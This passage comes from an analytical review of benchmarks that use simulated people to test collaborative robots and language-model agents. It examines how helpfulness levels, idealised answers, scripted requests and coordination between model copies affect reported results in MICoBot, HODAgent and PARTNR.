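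The simulated average also depends on how many unhelpful partners the researchers include. MICoBot succeeded in 37 of 40 trials at the two highest levels of helpfulness and in 14 of 40 at the two lowest. Weighting the levels equally is a sensible way to test a system under difficult conditions, but the average predicts success with real people only if a quarter of them never want to help. The trials with 18 people show that MICoBot works with real partners, but not that the simulated levels match the range of people who might own such a robot.

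Real people's willingness to help also changed during the conversation. They accepted 55% of MICoBot's requests at first and 86% after it had negotiated. One participant refused twice, then agreed to the next two requests after the robot explained that it couldn't use scissors. MICoBot's estimate of how likely this participant was to help fell to 5% and later rose to 80%.

In simulation, estimating the person's helpfulness seemed to make almost no difference. MICoBot succeeded in 51 of 80 trials with the estimate and 50 of 80 without it, probably because each simulated person had a fixed level of helpfulness, which left little change to track. The estimate may be more useful with real people, but Yu and colleagues didn't test MICoBot without it in their trials with real people.

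#### Profiles and perfect answers

The profile-based simulated people that He and colleagues took from *COOPERA* have undergone more checking for realism than most. The checks include the following:

- Real users who saw samples of behaviour could tell whether they came from the same simulated person 76% of the time.
- They matched behaviour to a description of the person's traits 71% of the time.
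- When a simulated person had the profile of a real participant, her intentions for the day resembled that participant's much more closely than those of a generic simulated person did. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the scores were 0.81 and 0.55.

These figures support the claim that the simulated people have recognisable habits, which Alice lacks. They cover what a person does during the day, but not how she responds to a robot that brings the wrong thing or interrupts her. Lifelike behaviour also doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking, as Zhou and colleagues found with software agents.

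He and colleagues' results on when a robot should ask questions depend heavily on how the simulated person answers. When the robot asks what she intends, the simulator gives it her true intention, which replaces the robot's own guess. She never mishears the question or gives a vague answer such as "the usual".

A worked example shows how much this could matter. He and colleagues score a robot by

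accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

Suppose a robot is right about what the person needs in 60% of steps, and can tell when it is wrong. If it never asks, it scores 0.6. If it asks one question in each of the other 40% of steps and every answer corrects it, its accuracy rises to 1 and it scores 1/1.4, or about 0.71. If only half of the answers correct it, its accuracy is 0.8 and it scores 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57, which is worse than never asking. Asking breaks even when 60% of the answers correct it.

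Two robots could therefore swap ranks if real people gave poor enough answers. A robot that asks often would lose the most from poor answers, so the simulated test favours it over one that relies on watching. The scoring by He and colleagues applies the same penalty to every question, although a person who doesn't mind being asked about dinner once might mind a great deal by the fourth time.

#### Requests from a script

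Alice never changes her goal, but users of a service robot often will. *HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a humanoid robot that should stay responsive while it moves. In one example, a user asks for directions, then picks a different destination when the robot is already on its way.

The simulated user follows a workflow that the researchers fix beforehand. The workflow determines which kinds of request the user can make, given what the robot has done so far, and a persona determines how the user words them. This combines the variety of a language model with some of the repeatability of a script, because every robot faces requests with the same purpose even if the wording varies.

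In 164 simulated cases, HODAgent succeeded 84.8% of the time with one underlying model and 91.5% with another, compared with about 75% and 73%, respectively, for the baseline. On a physical robot, it completed 63.3% of full tasks. The difference between simulated and physical success is weak evidence about the simulated user, because the physical trials also involved a different body, a real environment and a different way of collecting evidence. Chen and colleagues caution that they have not shown that task performance carries over from simulation.

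A better check of the simulated user would keep the simulated robot and let people make the requests. Some people would probably change their minds in ways the workflow doesn't allow, for example by starting a new request before finishing the last one. The existing design can only test a robot on interruptions that the benchmark's designers thought of.

### Whether language models adapt or teach

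A language model has an important advantage over Alice's planner because its prompt can include what has happened so far. If the helper keeps bringing plates, the model could in principle start on the forks. The simulated person in PARTNR also has an action for waiting, which would never be useful to Alice.

The language model coordinated badly. Chang and colleagues measured wasted effort as the share of successful actions that brought the task no closer to completion. This share rose from about 5% when the model worked alone to 21% when a second copy of it acted as the helper. The two copies often repeated each other's work and sometimes undid finished parts of the task.

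People's wasted effort rose only from 9% alone to 12% with the same helper. They wasted more effort than the language model when alone, but were much more efficient with the helper. The language model therefore doesn't make Alice's mistakes, but it makes others that people mostly avoid. Unlike Alice, it has a record of what happened, but it may still fetch a plate that is no longer needed.

Another result from PARTNR suggests that models have more trouble coordinating than doing the tasks themselves. When a single model chose the actions of both characters, wasted effort fell to 4% and the average number of steps dropped from 3,295 to 2,298, while the success rate hardly changed. Two copies acting separately couldn't arrive at the sensible division of work that one model planned when it controlled both partners. A more capable model might close this gap, which researchers could test by measuring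 whether its wasted effort rises as little as people's does when a helper joins.

Teaching is mostly absent because the benchmarks leave little to teach. In Habitat 3.0 the robot knows where both objects belong, in PARTNR both partners have the instruction, and in MICoBot's tasks both know the plan. Replacing the simulated partner with a person doesn't change this, because the person has no hidden goal to reveal. The trials with 30, 129 and 18 people are therefore evidence about dividing work, coping with mistakes and agreeing to requests, but not about whether people show a helper what they want.

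In He and colleagues' setup, the robot sees the first part of an activity and has to infer the rest. A person who knew this might teach the robot by beginning with the most revealing part. The simulated people choose what to do based on their profile, the time of day, the scene and their past behaviour. They don't consider what the robot has understood, so they have no reason to choose a more informative action. They tell the robot everything if it asks, but otherwise ignore it.
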